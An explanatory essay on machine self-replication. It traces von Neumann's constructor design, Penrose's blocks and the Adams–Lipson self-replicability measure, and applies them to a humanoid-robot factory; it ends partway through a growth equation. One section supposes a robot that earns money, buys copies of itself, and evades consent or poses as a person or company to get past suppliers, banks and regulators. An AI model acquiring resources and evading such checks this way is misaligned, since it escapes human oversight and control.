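# Self-replication and self-modification in AI machines when production is already automated

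## The question, the terms, and how a machine copies itself

Self-replication is when a machine or living thing makes another like itself. Self-modification is when a machine changes its own design or program. Both ideas are older than computers. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, a history of the subject, traces self-replication back to the late 1600s, when philosophers were debating René Descartes's view that animals are machines. The earliest direct mentions of a machine with offspring come from opponents of that view, who presented the idea as absurd. Within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), writers such as Samuel Butler were discussing machines that evolve as well as multiply. The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first rigorous theory in the late 1940s, and had to imagine surroundings in which his machine would find everything it needed. Modern factories come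 close to providing such surroundings, which makes it less clear what counts as self-replication.

UBTECH, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a new plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant mainly makes two series of industrial humanoids, the Walker S and the Cruzr, and finishes a robot every ten minutes. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 10,000 robots a year. Some of the plant's workers are Cruzr robots, and the company speaks of "robots building robots".

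The slogan describes a modest share of the work. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), which follows the company's own statement, reports that the Cruzr robots unload and stack pallets, load goods and carry materials. Other equipment does the final assembly: robot arms that work beside people, power-assisted manipulators, driverless vehicles and rotating work tables. Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules orders and material deliveries, and human staff work alongside the machines. Figure's *BotQ* announces that the American humanoid maker wants its own robots to do assembly work on its line as well as carry goods between stations.

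In a simpler hypothetical case, the line needs no people and every part is already in the store. A Cruzr comes up to the control panel and presses the start button, and some time later a second Cruzr leaves the line. Has the first one replicated itself?

One position is that the question hardly matters. On this view, the production line did the work, a timer or an accidental press of the button would have had the same effect, and "self-replication" is too grand a name for a trivial event. Attention should instead go to whether a machine can change its own design, because only then can it become something its makers did not plan.

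People who hold the other position accept that description of who did what but reject the conclusion. There are now two robots where there was one, the second can press the button too, and the number of robots can keep rising without any change in design. Living things also depend heavily on their surroundings, and we still say they reproduce.

### Four terms and a prefix

Part of this disagreement is about words, and four of them need exact meanings.

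Replication means making a copy that matches the original within a stated tolerance. For example, a program replicates when it writes a bit-for-bit copy of its own file to a second disk.

Reproduction is copying in which variations can arise and later copies can inherit them. For example, when a bacterium divides, one daughter cell may carry a mutation and pass it on to its descendants.

Self-modification means that a machine changes its own design, program or learned parameters, for better or worse. For example, a robot modifies itself when it rewrites the routine that controls its grip, whether it then drops fewer parts or more.

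Self-improvement: self-modification that makes the machine better at some stated task. The robot's new routine makes it drop fewer parts.

Whether a robot counts as a copy can depend on the tolerance in the definition of replication. Gasgoo reports that every robot from Liuzhou has its own serial number, linked to a record of its parts, their batches and its test results. No two of the robots are alike in every respect, so anyone who wants to count copies has to say which differences to ignore. A Cruzr that leaves the line with an empty memory is a copy if only its body has to match, but not if it must also be able to do what the first one did, including pressing the button.

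Reproduction and self-modification both involve change, but to different machines. In reproduction, the change appears in a descendant while the parent stays the same. A self-modifying machine changes itself and need not have any descendants.

The literature uses these words more loosely. Von Neumann wrote "self-reproduction" even when he meant making an exact copy. *Self-Reproducing Machines* uses "standard-replicators" for machines that copy themselves faithfully and "evo-replicators" for machines whose copies can also vary and evolve.

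The same book concedes that the prefix "self" is inexact. Strictly, no system reproduces itself, because the copies come from the interaction of a suitable structure with a suitable environment. The mathematician John Kemeny made a similar point in a 1955 article, which *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study of self-replicating systems, quotes with approval. Kemeny wrote that if reproduction means creating a thing like the original out of nothing, then no machine can do it, "but neither can a human being".

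The substrate of a self-copying machine is everything its surroundings supply: materials, parts, energy and other machines. Every replicator has a substrate, but some rely on it more than others. *Self-Reproducing Machines* uses a fairly strict definition, under which a machine or a whole manufacturing plant must be able to copy itself after collecting and processing the raw materials. The Cruzr at the control panel falls far short of this definition. On a strict reading, the first machine that von Neumann imagined also fails to meet it, yet his result is still considered meaningful.

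### Constructor, copier, controller and description

Von Neumann's 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata* started from a puzzle about complexity. If one machine can build another, it must in some way contain a complete description of the other, as well as equipment that reads the description and carries it out. The builder therefore seems bound to be more complicated than the machine it builds, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

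Von Neumann turned to the work of the English logician Alan Turing to solve this problem. In the 1930s Turing had shown that one computing machine can imitate any other, even a larger one, if it is given a description of the other machine on a tape. Turing's machines produce only marks on tape, and von Neumann wanted to apply the same method to a machine that builds machines. He returned to the design in lectures in 1949 and in an unfinished manuscript. His colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed both after von Neumann's death, and they appeared as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

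The design has four components, for which he used three Roman letters and a Greek one.

The description, φ (phi), is a set of instructions stored on a tape or on something that serves as one. φ(X) is the description of a machine X. Von Neumann thought it better for the tape to list the building steps in order than to list the pieces and how they fit together. In *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, Taylor calls the first kind of description a recipe and the second a blueprint.

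A is the constructor, the component that builds things by following a description. Given the description φ(X), it gathers parts from its surroundings and builds X.

B, the copier, makes another φ(X) without acting on any of the instructions. In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann called it "nothing more subtle" than a machine that reads one punched tape and punches a second one to match.

C is the controller. It switches A and B on at the right moments, joins the new machine to its copy of the description, and separates the pair from the original machine.

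Taylor sets the scheme out in a compact notation, in which a plus sign joins components into one machine and the arrow stands for a process of construction:

A + φ(X) → X

B + φ(X) → φ(X)

A + B + C + φ(X) → X + φ(X)

Up to this point X can be any machine that the available parts allow, a crane or a clock, and nothing has copied itself. The last step is to choose for X the machine A + B + C, and to put the description of that machine on the tape:

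A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The machine and tape on the left have produced an identical machine and tape, which is replication in the terms above. Von Neumann also wanted reproduction, so he let the tape describe an additional machine, D, in which inheritable mutations could occur without harming the copying.

The formula does not show how the machine uses and copies the description on its tape. In the 1949 version, A and B each use up the description they work from. C therefore has B go first and make two descriptions from the one. A uses up one of these in building the new A + B + C, and C attaches the other to the new machine. The offspring is complete, but the parent has no description left and can build nothing more. In a note to von Neumann's text, Burks solves this by having B make three copies, one for A to use up, one for the offspring and one for the parent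 to keep. The problem does not arise in the 1948 lecture, where A builds first and leaves the description intact for B to copy.

Substituting A + B + C for X can look like a trick, because C is the component that handles X and X now contains C. Von Neumann answered that he had specified A and B before he mentioned any particular X, and had specified C in terms that hold for every X, so he could then choose an X that includes all three. In the 1948 lecture, he explained this through the order of events. A + B + C is complete before anyone writes its description, and attaching the description afterwards does not change A + B + C.

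He added that the components can replicate only in combination. A can only build an object from a description, and B can only copy a description. C can start other components, join things together and separate them, but he wrote that it is "far from having any kind of creative or reproductive ability."

In these terms, the robot at the control panel does a fraction of C's job by pressing the button, while the arms, tables and vehicles on the line do A's job. The robot doesn't need a plan of a Cruzr to press a button, so the description can stay in the factory's computers, and no copy has to travel with the new robot. In von Neumann's formula, the offspring also contains a copy of all the building equipment, whereas the line in Liuzhou produces robots but not another line.

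### Does the description need a description?

According to an old objection, which *Theoretical Background* lists among the common arguments against machine replication, no machine could work like this. To make a duplicate, the machine would have to use a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so a full description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

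Von Neumann quantified the difficulty in a second model, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had suggested because it suits exact proof better than a model with moving parts. The model is an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. A "machine" is a pattern of states in one region of the grid, and building a machine means producing the right pattern in another region.

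Take a machine that fits into a rectangle of α by β squares. Its description needs one number for the state of each square, which makes αβ numbers, and six more for the size and position of the rectangle. It needs a comma between each number and the next, αβ + 5 in all, and a full stop at the end. Even if every number takes up only one square of tape, the length of the description is

(αβ + 6) + (αβ + 5) + 1 = 2αβ + 12.

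A machine of 100 by 100 squares occupies 10,000 squares, and its description occupies at least 20,012, so the description cannot fit inside the machine. Enlarging the rectangle to make room for the tape does not help, because the tape must then describe the larger rectangle and grows twice as fast as the rectangle does. Von Neumann acknowledged that many other codes are possible, but he knew of none that removes the difficulty when used directly in this way.

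His solution leaves the tape out of the description, so φ(A + B + C) covers only A, B and C. The offspring still needs its own tape, which B makes by copying the description. The machine therefore uses the description twice, once when A follows it as instructions and once when B copies it as a row of marks. B needs no description of the row because it copies the marks one at a time, much as a clerk can copy out a page in a language he cannot read.

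For the same reason, B can have a fixed, limited size and still copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann regarded this as the essential step, which overturns the apparent rule that a builder must exceed what it builds. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the designs of the mid-twentieth century, likewise explains that using the tape in two ways avoids an infinite regress. It compares the machine to an enormously complex Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explain that the machine has to copy the description as well as follow it because the description "cannot describe itself".

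The tape stays the same length from parent to offspring, but if the objection were sound, it would have to contain ever more levels of description. The offspring starts with A + B + C and φ(A + B + C), as its parent did, and can replicate in the same way.

Instead of using a description, a machine might inspect its own body and copy what it finds. *Theoretical Background* also reports an objection to this method, which is that the part that does the perceiving cannot perceive itself, so the inspection is never complete. The chapter replies that a machine with several perceiving parts can use them to inspect one another.

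Von Neumann had other reasons to prefer a tape. Examining a working part means stimulating it and watching how it reacts, which may change other parts of the machine while it is being copied. A tape is static and forms a simple chain, whereas a machine's parts connect in all directions, making it hard to keep track of which have been examined. He also suspected that copying directly, without a description, would lead to logical paradoxes. That suspicion appears to have been too strong, at least as a general rule, since Taylor points to systems by Richard Laing and by Ibáñez and colleagues that copy themselves by self-inspection. Using a description is the more general method, but not the only one.

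The scheme requires no comprehension, because A carries out one step at a time, B copies one mark at a time, and neither operation requires a view of the whole machine. This answers an objection that *Theoretical Background* also records, that a machine would have to comprehend itself before it could copy itself, and that a part cannot comprehend the whole.

A detailed design also supports the argument. Von Neumann worked out much of a universal constructor in the grid model, and Burks showed how to complete it. The design was far too large for the computers of the 1950s. *From Idea to Reality* gives Kemeny's estimate that one machine with its tape would occupy about 200,000 squares, and that simulating the making of a single offspring would take at least twice as many. Umberto Pesavento published the first working implementation, with some simplifications, in 1995.

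### A machine in a sea of parts

The grid settles the logical question, but nothing in it has weight or has to travel. Von Neumann's earlier model is closer to a workshop. He described it only informally, and Burks later reconstructed the details from the notes and memories of people who had heard von Neumann lecture in Princeton in June 1948.

The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts of eight kinds. Four handle signals: one passes a signal on if it receives either of two inputs, one only if it receives both, one only if it receives the first without the second, and one emits signals. The fifth is a rigid girder. The sixth welds two parts together, the seventh cuts a joint, and the eighth is a "muscle" that contracts to zero length when a signal reaches it. To join two girders, the machine contracts one muscle between them and another that pulls a welding part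 to the same spot. All the ends come together, the welding part fuses the girders, and the muscles relax. The tape is a long chain of girders in which a short side piece at a junction stands for a one and a bare junction for a zero.

*Theoretical Background* retells the process but changes the setting to a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part and tests whether it is the kind the current instruction calls for. Burks's reconstruction in von Neumann's book suggests how this test might work. The machine sends a signal into the part. A signal-passing part transmits it, a girder does not, and a muscle contracts. The machine throws back parts of the wrong kind until it finds the right one, then finds the next part in the same way and joins the two. When the offspring's body is complete, the parent copies its own tape onto the offspring's blank tape, and the last instruction starts the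 offspring up.

The machine searches, identifies, sorts, assembles and copies, but it does not make any of its parts. The girders and muscles are supplied ready-made. *Theoretical Background* counts this as a conceptual problem for the model, because the parts are fairly complex and the machine's universe happens to contain exactly the ones it needs.

Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the parts as given he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He also warned that choosing parts that are too large makes the problem disappear altogether. He left energy for later, suggesting that a battery might one day be added to the list of parts. *From Idea to Reality* observes that the design also has no means of upkeep, so damage from outside could easily disable the machine. The model leaves out mining, refining, component manufacture, power and repair,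 and a copying machine in a real factory would have to get these from its substrate or provide them itself.

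## The argument that copying is trivial once the parts are supplied

Von Neumann's floating machine finds its girders and muscles ready-made, and the Cruzr at the control panel finds an entire production line. The more the surroundings supply, the less the machine has to do, until its self-replication looks like an empty achievement. The argument for that conclusion has more steps than it first appears to have. In a reconstruction, which is not any one writer's wording, it runs:

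1. A production line for a certain kind of machine already exists, and the surroundings supply parts and energy.
2. A machine of that kind can set the line going.
3. Setting the line going takes one simple act, which a timer could perform just as well.
4. The line does the rest of the work, from the first part to the finished copy.
5. If the surroundings do nearly all the work of copying a machine, the copying is trivial.
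6. The machine's self-replication is therefore trivial.
7. A trivial capacity reveals little about the machine that has it, and adds no danger of its own.
8. Anyone who wants to understand or control such machines should therefore set self-replication aside and ask whether they can change their own design.

Replication can reasonably be called trivial when the surroundings do nearly all the work, and by that definition the Cruzr's replication is trivial. But the argument also assumes that the machine can start the line at all, which is doubtful. It is also doubtful to infer from triviality in this sense that people can learn little from the replication or that it can do little damage.

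### Parts that are too large

Defenders of the argument can cite von Neumann's 1949 lectures, in which he said that any result about machines that build machines depends heavily on the choice of elementary parts, and that no rigorous rule exists for choosing them. If the parts are whole living organisms, or things like them, they already contain the functions that the theory ought to explain, and "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it." Someone who accepts nothing bigger than an atom, on the other hand, gets stuck in physics and chemistry and never reaches the question of how to organise a machine. Von Neumann compared choosing parts to choosing axioms in geometry, where nobody wants to assume the theorems he hopes to prove, and left the choice to common sense.

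For the Cruzr, the ready-made item is the production line, which can already turn parts into a Cruzr. Watching a finger press a button teaches an engineer nothing about how one machine could build another.

But von Neumann's warning is about explanation. He wanted to know how parts that cannot copy themselves can form a whole that can, and starting with large parts hides that question. Even with large parts, though, the factory still ends up with a second robot.

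*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes an extreme example of replication from large parts, taken from a 1980 NASA study. One conveyor belt carries industrial robots that are 99.99% complete and lack only a fuse, and another carries fuses. A working robot takes a fuse and pushes it into an unfinished robot, producing a physical duplicate of itself. The NASA team considered this almost the most trivial replication imaginable, because nearly all the order in the new robot was there before the old one touched it.

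The fuse robot has more to do than the Cruzr. It has to find a fuse and a fuse holder and fit one into the other, while the Cruzr only has to press a button. But the fuse robot's duplicates are already nearly complete, and someone else could finish them at any time. The next Cruzr is still a stock of motors, joints and circuit boards, and will remain so until something starts the production line.

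### The fallacy of the substrate

Freitas and Merkle draw a very different lesson from the fuse robot. They regard replication as a manufacturing process in which a device turns inputs into outputs, and the device is self-replicating if the outputs are identical to it in structure. They place no restriction on the inputs, which could be a hot plasma with equal numbers of atoms of all 92 natural elements, blocks of pure elements, bars and wire, gears and levers, or complete motors and computer chips. On this view, the fuse robot has "undeniably" replicated.

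They call the opposing mistake the "fallacy of the substrate", which means defining replication, or a replicator, without mentioning what the replicator works on. One version is to insist that only copying from highly disordered matter is true replication.

Biological examples support their argument. They quote the physicist Christoph Adami on *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like illness. He estimates its complexity at a little under a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it cannot survive there and its genome corresponds to nothing in those environments. Sol Spiegelman's RNA, which copied itself very quickly in a well-supplied test tube, could not have lasted outside it. Simple chemical replicators also resemble the fuse robot, since a template molecule brings together two ready-made halves that match the template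 once joined.

This is a good answer to anyone who denies that the Cruzr replicates at all. It is a weaker answer to the argument above, because someone can accept that the Cruzr replicates and still call the replication trivial. But if replication is always relative to a substrate, so is triviality. The same fuse robot's replication is trivial beside a belt of nearly finished robots and impossible in a scrapyard.

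Freitas and Merkle also concede that the choice of substrate matters in practice. Replication has the most economic value when its inputs are cheap, and nearly complete robots could be expensive inputs unless an earlier manufacturing step can make them from something cheaper. A replicator that can use many kinds of input can survive in more places, which may increase its self-replicability, a property that Adams and Lipson quantify.

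### Penrose's blocks

A physical replicator can be very simple. In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, described one made of two wooden blocks. Lionel Penrose explained in Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself* (1959) that they wanted to avoid "the encumbrance of prefabricated units such as wheels and photoelectric cells".

Freitas and Merkle give the ground rules that the Penroses drew up to exclude ordinary chain reactions. The replicator must assemble simpler units from its surroundings. The same units must allow more than one design. No replicating design may form except as a copy of an existing structure, called the seed.

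The blocks come in two shapes, A and B, and sit in a channel where they can slide and tilt but cannot pass each other. If the channel contains only single blocks, shaking it from side to side makes them collide but never link. If it also contains a linked pair, AB, single blocks that collide with the pair tip into the position in which they can hook together, and more AB pairs form. Starting with a BA pair instead produces only BA pairs.

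Penrose then designed a machine that could move about in two dimensions. Its seed is two columns held together by a pair of hooks. When a loose column joins them, it releases one hook and sets a blocking device, so that only one more column can attach. The fourth column releases the other hook, and the group splits in the middle into two pairs, each a replica of the seed.

In these systems, the seed contributes little to the copying. In the simple version, a hand supplies the motion, the channel keeps the blocks in line, and the shapes of the blocks account for the rest. But no pairs form without a seed, and the seed determines which of the two possible pairs will fill the channel. The Cruzr contributes even less when it presses start on a line that makes only one model, because it does not determine what is made.

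Von Neumann guessed in 1949 that a machine would need millions of parts to build another as complicated as itself. According to Freitas and Merkle, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane later inferred that a replicator might need as many as 100,000, but Penrose's simplest seed has only two. Von Neumann had added that the minimum depends on how one defines the parts, which helps explain the difference. He had in mind parts with simple properties, while much of the solution is already built into the shapes of Penrose's blocks.

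*From Idea to Reality* describes a model railway that Homer Jacobson, a chemistry professor in New York, adapted in 1958 to demonstrate self-replication. Two types of car circulate on an oval track. One type stores instructions, and the other has sensors and controls the points. A linked pair on a siding picks out one car of each type as they pass and steers them onto the next siding, where they form another pair. Jacobson acknowledged that his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts", whereas living things are complex assemblies of simple parts. He suggested grading such models for elegance, with higher grades for simpler parts and a simpler environment.

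### Easy, uninformative or harmless

"Trivial" can mean that replication is easy, that "self-replicating" is an uninformative label, or that the replication is harmless. The examples so far mostly concern the first meaning.

Copying from supplied parts can be easy for the robot but hard for the people who prepare it. NASA's team also proposed a demonstration between the fuse robot and von Neumann's machine. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, a depot holds the subassemblies for two more robots, with each part in a known place in a bin. Robot 1 builds Robot 2 by fetching about two dozen subassemblies and putting together a base, a computer, an arm and a camera mast. It then plugs in Robot 2's power cord, copies its own software onto a blank diskette, inserts the diskette in Robot 2 and presses the start button. This takes less than an hour, and Robot 2 must then build Robot 3 to show that it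 can replicate too. The team expected the preparation to take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million at 1980 prices.

Specialists may disagree about how difficult replication is because copying can be simple while designing suitable parts is hard. Freitas and Merkle call replication fundamentally simple, while *Go Forth and Replicate* (Sipper and Reggia, 2001) reports that it has proved so difficult that most researchers study it in simulation. The mathematician Edward Moore, who built his own set of Penrose's basic blocks, advised doubters to try working out the two shapes themselves.

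The label "trivial" is a problem because researchers disagree about what it excludes. Taylor distinguishes two scales. The first measures how far a thing carries its own copying procedure rather than relying on the laws of its world. The second measures heredity, meaning how many variants of the thing could also copy themselves. Most later research used the first, although von Neumann cared about the second. He noticed that growing crystals copy themselves by any naive definition, yet nobody wants to count them. To exclude them, he required inheritable mutations, which are a requirement for reproduction rather than replication.

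The computer scientist Christopher Langton proposed another requirement: a replicator must both copy its instructions and follow them, as in von Neumann's design. Researchers then designed smaller and smaller replicators that were still meant to meet it. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of this work, says the smallest of them are hard to call truly non-trivial, and suggests that their complexity is "in the eyes of the observer". *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) adds the condition that a replicator and its copies must be able to do something non-trivial after the copying, such as run through a repeating cycle. It leaves a full ranking of stricter conditions as an open problem.

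It is more useful to interfere with the process and see what changes. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) asks what separates an object that copies itself from one that its surroundings copy. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells like von Neumann's. In one well-known example, each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, any finite pattern eventually turns into four separate copies, later into sixteen, and so on. However intricate the pattern is, it contributes nothing to the copying, because the rule would copy any other pattern too. An object's complexity is therefore not evidence that it copies itself.

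Doubrovinski's test for self-reproduction requires two components, a code and a machine. Changes to the code appear in the offspring, but changes to the machine do not, because the offspring gets a new machine built from the code. A self-reproducer must multiply, its code must be enough to determine its machine, and its code must stop being copied when the machine is removed. In an abstract model, Doubrovinski proves that no criterion based only on the observed run can establish whether a machine was built from its description or copied whole by something else.

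The Cruzr does badly on this test. A dent in its arm will not be copied to the next robot, but neither will a change to anything else inside it, because the design file is stored on the factory's computers. Editing that file changes every later Cruzr. Production would continue if the robot were replaced by a timer that pressed the button.

The argument is therefore right that "self-replicating" reveals little about the Cruzr. But this is because of where the description is located and how easily the robot can be replaced, not because its task is easy. Penrose's seed also has an easy task, yet only another seed can replace it. Even when the label reveals little about a machine's internal organisation, it can still be useful to know that something copies itself easily in a common substrate, because there may soon be many of it.

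The inference that easy copying is harmless is even weaker, because some trivial replicators kill people. Walker and Davies (2012), in *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, count biological viruses as trivial replicators, along with crystals, Penrose's blocks and computer viruses. Such replicators rely on the physics and chemistry of their surroundings instead of an explicit program for their own construction, and their building blocks are typically not much simpler than the whole.

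It is debatable whether biological viruses are trivial replicators. Walker and Davies also describe a trivial replicator as one that a much shorter description can specify. That is true of a crystal, which repeats a small unit, but hardly of a virus, whose genome is not one short sequence repeated. Viruses also mutate and pass on the mutations, so they are far from trivial on Taylor's scale of heredity. A computer virus is a safer counterexample, because it can copy itself bit for bit on computers it had no part in building and destroy the files on each of them.

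Prions are an even closer comparison. Freitas and Merkle call them a crude biological analogue of Penrose's blocks. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same kind misfold on contact, much as a linked pair tips loose blocks into position, and the resulting brain diseases are fatal. When a film of Penrose's blocks was shown at a genetics congress in 1958, the *Montreal Gazette* worried about a replicator that got "out of control". The blocks would never have done so, because they stop replicating when the loose blocks run out or the shaking ends. The decisive difference is that prions replicate in a living brain rather than a toy channel.

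### Having a line and commanding it

The argument also assumes that the machine can start the production line, which may not be true even where a line exists. In Taylor's terms, the Cruzr depends on assisted reproduction, which needs machinery beyond the thing being copied and the laws of its world. Such assistance usually has conditions. Jacobson's list of essentials for any reproducing system includes an adequate supply of parts and a usable source of energy, and in NASA's demonstration people stock the depot before Robot 1 makes its first move.

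If a factory's owners have stocked parts for 100 robots, paid the electricity bill, serviced the equipment and left the control panel unlocked, a robot only has to press start. At the Liuzhou pace of one robot every ten minutes, the line finishes the hundredth in just under 17 hours, then stops for lack of parts.

The new robots can also press the button, but this does not speed up production. Even with an unlimited store of parts, the line would complete six robots an hour, however many robots stood at the panel. Doubrovinski mentions a proposal from soft-matter physics to define self-reproduction by exponential growth in the number of copies when building blocks are in excess. The robot at the button fails that test because its copies do not increase the line's capacity. To increase production, they would have to build more lines, and whether they could is a question of closure.

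The argument describes this case accurately. The robot does so little that a timer could replace it. Any danger comes from the people who left a stocked line running behind an unlocked panel. An infected cell is similar to that line, since its machinery builds viruses from the instructions it receives, largely without checking where they came from.

A robot that comes to the same factory with nothing arranged first needs an order that the factory will accept, with a model, a quantity, a delivery address and a customer's name. It then has to wait its turn behind other customers.

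Copying also has to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that a Cruzr costs $30,000 and that the robot can earn $100 a day after its own running costs. It can afford a copy after 300 days, so the ten minutes at the end of the line add almost nothing to the time each copy takes. If the copy can earn at the same rate and both save for copies of their own, the number of robots doubles every 300 days for as long as there is enough work and the factory can keep up. Unlike the growth from the robot at the button, this growth is exponential, because each copy earns money to buy more. Edward Moore, who in 1956 proposed machines that would copy themselves from air, water and soil, thought the number of machines would at least have to double faster than money does at compound interest. Money takes about 14 years to double at 5% a year, so the robots in this example would easily meet his condition.

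If the factory is in business, the factory's price covers energy, parts and maintenance. If the line is idle, the robot has to buy electricity, order motors and circuit boards from other firms, and repair worn grippers or find someone who will.

A machine that can pay for a copy of itself may still not be allowed to buy one. The factory can turn away a customer it cannot identify, and a regulator can forbid the sale. A machine generally cannot sign a contract or hold a bank account in its own name, so it would need a person or a company to act for it, or would have to pose as one. Copying the robot's design also does not copy its account, its record as a reliable customer or its licence to operate, because these depend on other people. To replicate in turn, the new robot must share its parent's or obtain its own.

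Replication is difficult for this robot. If it succeeds, an observer learns that, unlike a timer, it can plan over months, earn and manage money, deal with suppliers, and gain people's consent or get around it.

A defender of the argument could answer that these abilities are general, and that a robot with them could just as well order a lorry. That is fair, and it suggests that command over resources is the remarkable thing and self-replication is one use of it. But if the new robots have the same abilities, they can earn money and order more robots, which a lorry cannot do. Buying copies then increases the command over resources that made the purchase possible.

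Neither robot has changed its design. They differ in skills, money and standing, and someone who followed the argument's advice would overlook this by asking only whether a machine can alter its own design. The ways to stop them also differ. Locking the panel or not refilling the store is enough to stop the robot at the button. The robot that has to obtain everything depends on a factory, a bank, several suppliers and the authorities, and any one of them can halt it by refusing, unless it finds a substitute.

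## Measuring what the machine adds to its surroundings

The robot that presses the button and the robot that has to earn its copy both end up with a second robot, so saying that both replicate hides how differently they got there. In *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction*, Zyga (2007) quotes Victor Zykov, a Cornell University engineer who built self-copying robots, on the general difficulty of deciding what counts as self-replication. We can judge a case by how closely the copy resembles the original, how much the surroundings helped, or how complex the machine is compared with its parts. None of these criteria has a natural cut-off, so a yes-or-no answer depends on the threshold someone chooses.

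Some earlier criteria for self-reproduction excluded too much. Burks wanted a self-reproducing automaton to have a certain minimum complexity, and proposed that it must also be a Turing machine. Langton objected that this would also exclude every natural replicator, because nobody had shown any of them to be equivalent to a Turing machine. Edward Moore required a pattern on a grid to be able to produce any number of offspring, which suits an endless grid but not a finite world with predators.

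Adams and Lipson (2003), in *A Universal Framework for Self-Replication*, treat self-replication as a quantity that can be large or small, instead of drawing a line between things that self-replicate and things that don't. They assign this quantity to a thing together with the state of everything around it. Their fuller account, *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009), gives the example of snowshoe hares, which are good replicators in a northern forest, poor ones in a desert and abysmal ones in deep space.

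### How the score works

Self-replicability measures how much a thing's presence now raises the number of similar things later, regardless of what does the copying. Adams and Lipson defend this choice with three imaginary types of robot. Type A can build a B and can convert a B into a C. Type B can do nothing, and type C can convert a B into an A. A single A builds two Bs and converts one into a C, which converts the other B into an A. There are now two As, although no robot has built one.

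To calculate the score for a thing S, take two versions of the same surroundings. S is present at the start of one version. The other lacks S but otherwise differs from the first as little as possible. Let both run under the same laws, and at each moment record the "presence" of S, which is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of the surroundings matches S within a stated tolerance. For objects that one can count, this is the number of copies divided by the number of things of all kinds. Add up the presence over time in each version, divide the first total by the second, take the natural logarithm, and let the period grow without limit:

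R = lim (t → ∞) log [ ∫₀ᵗ P₁(τ) dτ / ∫₀ᵗ P₀(τ) dτ ]

P₁ is the presence of S at time τ if S was there at the start, and P₀ is its presence at τ if S was not. A score of zero means that the first S made no difference in the long run, and a negative score means that it led to fewer things of its kind.

The measure adds up over time because some creatures, such as mayflies, appear as adults only briefly, so a comparison at any one moment could give almost any result. It uses a logarithm because, when populations grow exponentially, a slightly later start could otherwise produce an arbitrarily large difference between two scores.

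The simplest worked example is a ring of seven cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. S is a row of three black cells. Adams and Lipson start one ring with four black cells in a row, which contains S. They start another with one of the middle two cells turned white, so that it does not contain S. Over a repeating cycle of fourteen steps, S appears 13 times in the first ring and 7 times in the second, so its score is log(13/7), or about 0.62. If they turn an end cell of the four white instead, the score is zero.

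The score depends on what one takes to be "the same surroundings without S", which is a weakness. On a factory floor, the smallest change that leaves no working robot may be pulling out one fuse, which any passer-by could put back. Removing the whole robot is a bigger change and could give a different score.

The score also depends on where the seed is placed, as Adams and Lipson found with Penrose's blocks. The original blocks have an infinite score, since no linked pair ever forms without a seed. To get a finite score, Adams and Lipson simulated a row of blocks with slightly rounded ends, so that two loose blocks had a 1% chance of linking when they collided, leaning left or right with equal probability. The collisions always began at the left end of the row. A seed placed there made every block lean the same way as the seed. Only half would have done so without it, so the score is log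 2, or about 0.69. An identical seed at the right end of a very long row scores almost zero, because most of the blocks have already linked by themselves when the collisions reach it.

### The factory that copies anything

Adams and Lipson themselves raise an objection to a score that ignores what does the work of replication. A factory might automatically copy whatever is placed in it, and then even an inert object would count as a self-replicator. They hope that such trivial cases will be recognizable by small scores of the form log((c + t)/t), where c is a constant. This expression tends to zero as the time t grows.

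The hope is based on a model in which pulses of light travel round a closed loop of optical fibre and irregularities in the fibre split them. With two irregularities on opposite sides of the loop, a single pulse becomes an opposite pair within one circuit. Starting with the pair therefore gains only one circuit over starting with a single pulse, which is negligible in the long run.

But the same model provides evidence against the hope. When the irregularities divide the loop in irrational proportions, the simulated scores that appeared to settle were between 0.5 and 0.9. Adams and Lipson call these values low, yet they are about as high as the best score for Penrose's blocks and the score for the three black cells. The scores don't show that the loop does all the work in this case.

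The copy-anything factory itself is a harder case for this measure. If somebody puts a teapot into it, teapots start coming out. Without that first teapot there would never have been any, so the denominator is zero. Adams and Lipson leave the score undefined if S could never arise in the version without it, but later say that the score is then infinite, and neither result is close to zero.

On this measure, the score of the Cruzr at the control panel depends on what would actually have happened without it. If nobody else would ever have started the line, its score is infinite. If a timer would have started the line ten days later, and parts never run out, its score tends to zero, because a ten-day lead becomes negligible over years of steady output. The objection that a timer could have done the Cruzr's job therefore holds only if a timer would actually have started the line.

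Adams and Lipson also suggest grading triviality by finding the simplest surroundings in which each thing reaches a given score. A cell needs raw materials and energy, while a virus needs these and a cell, so the virus is more trivial.

The ranking depends on how much machinery the surroundings must contain, not on how common such surroundings are. A robot that buys its copies needs a lot of machinery around it, but much of the world already has that machinery.

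### One more robot, and robots as a class

A line that already makes robots suits Adams and Lipson's hope better than the teapot does. Let N be the number of robots, and let it grow according to

dN/dt = a + bN.

Here a is the number of robots the line makes per day regardless of what the robots do, and b is the number each existing robot adds per day through its own work. Suppose a is 100.

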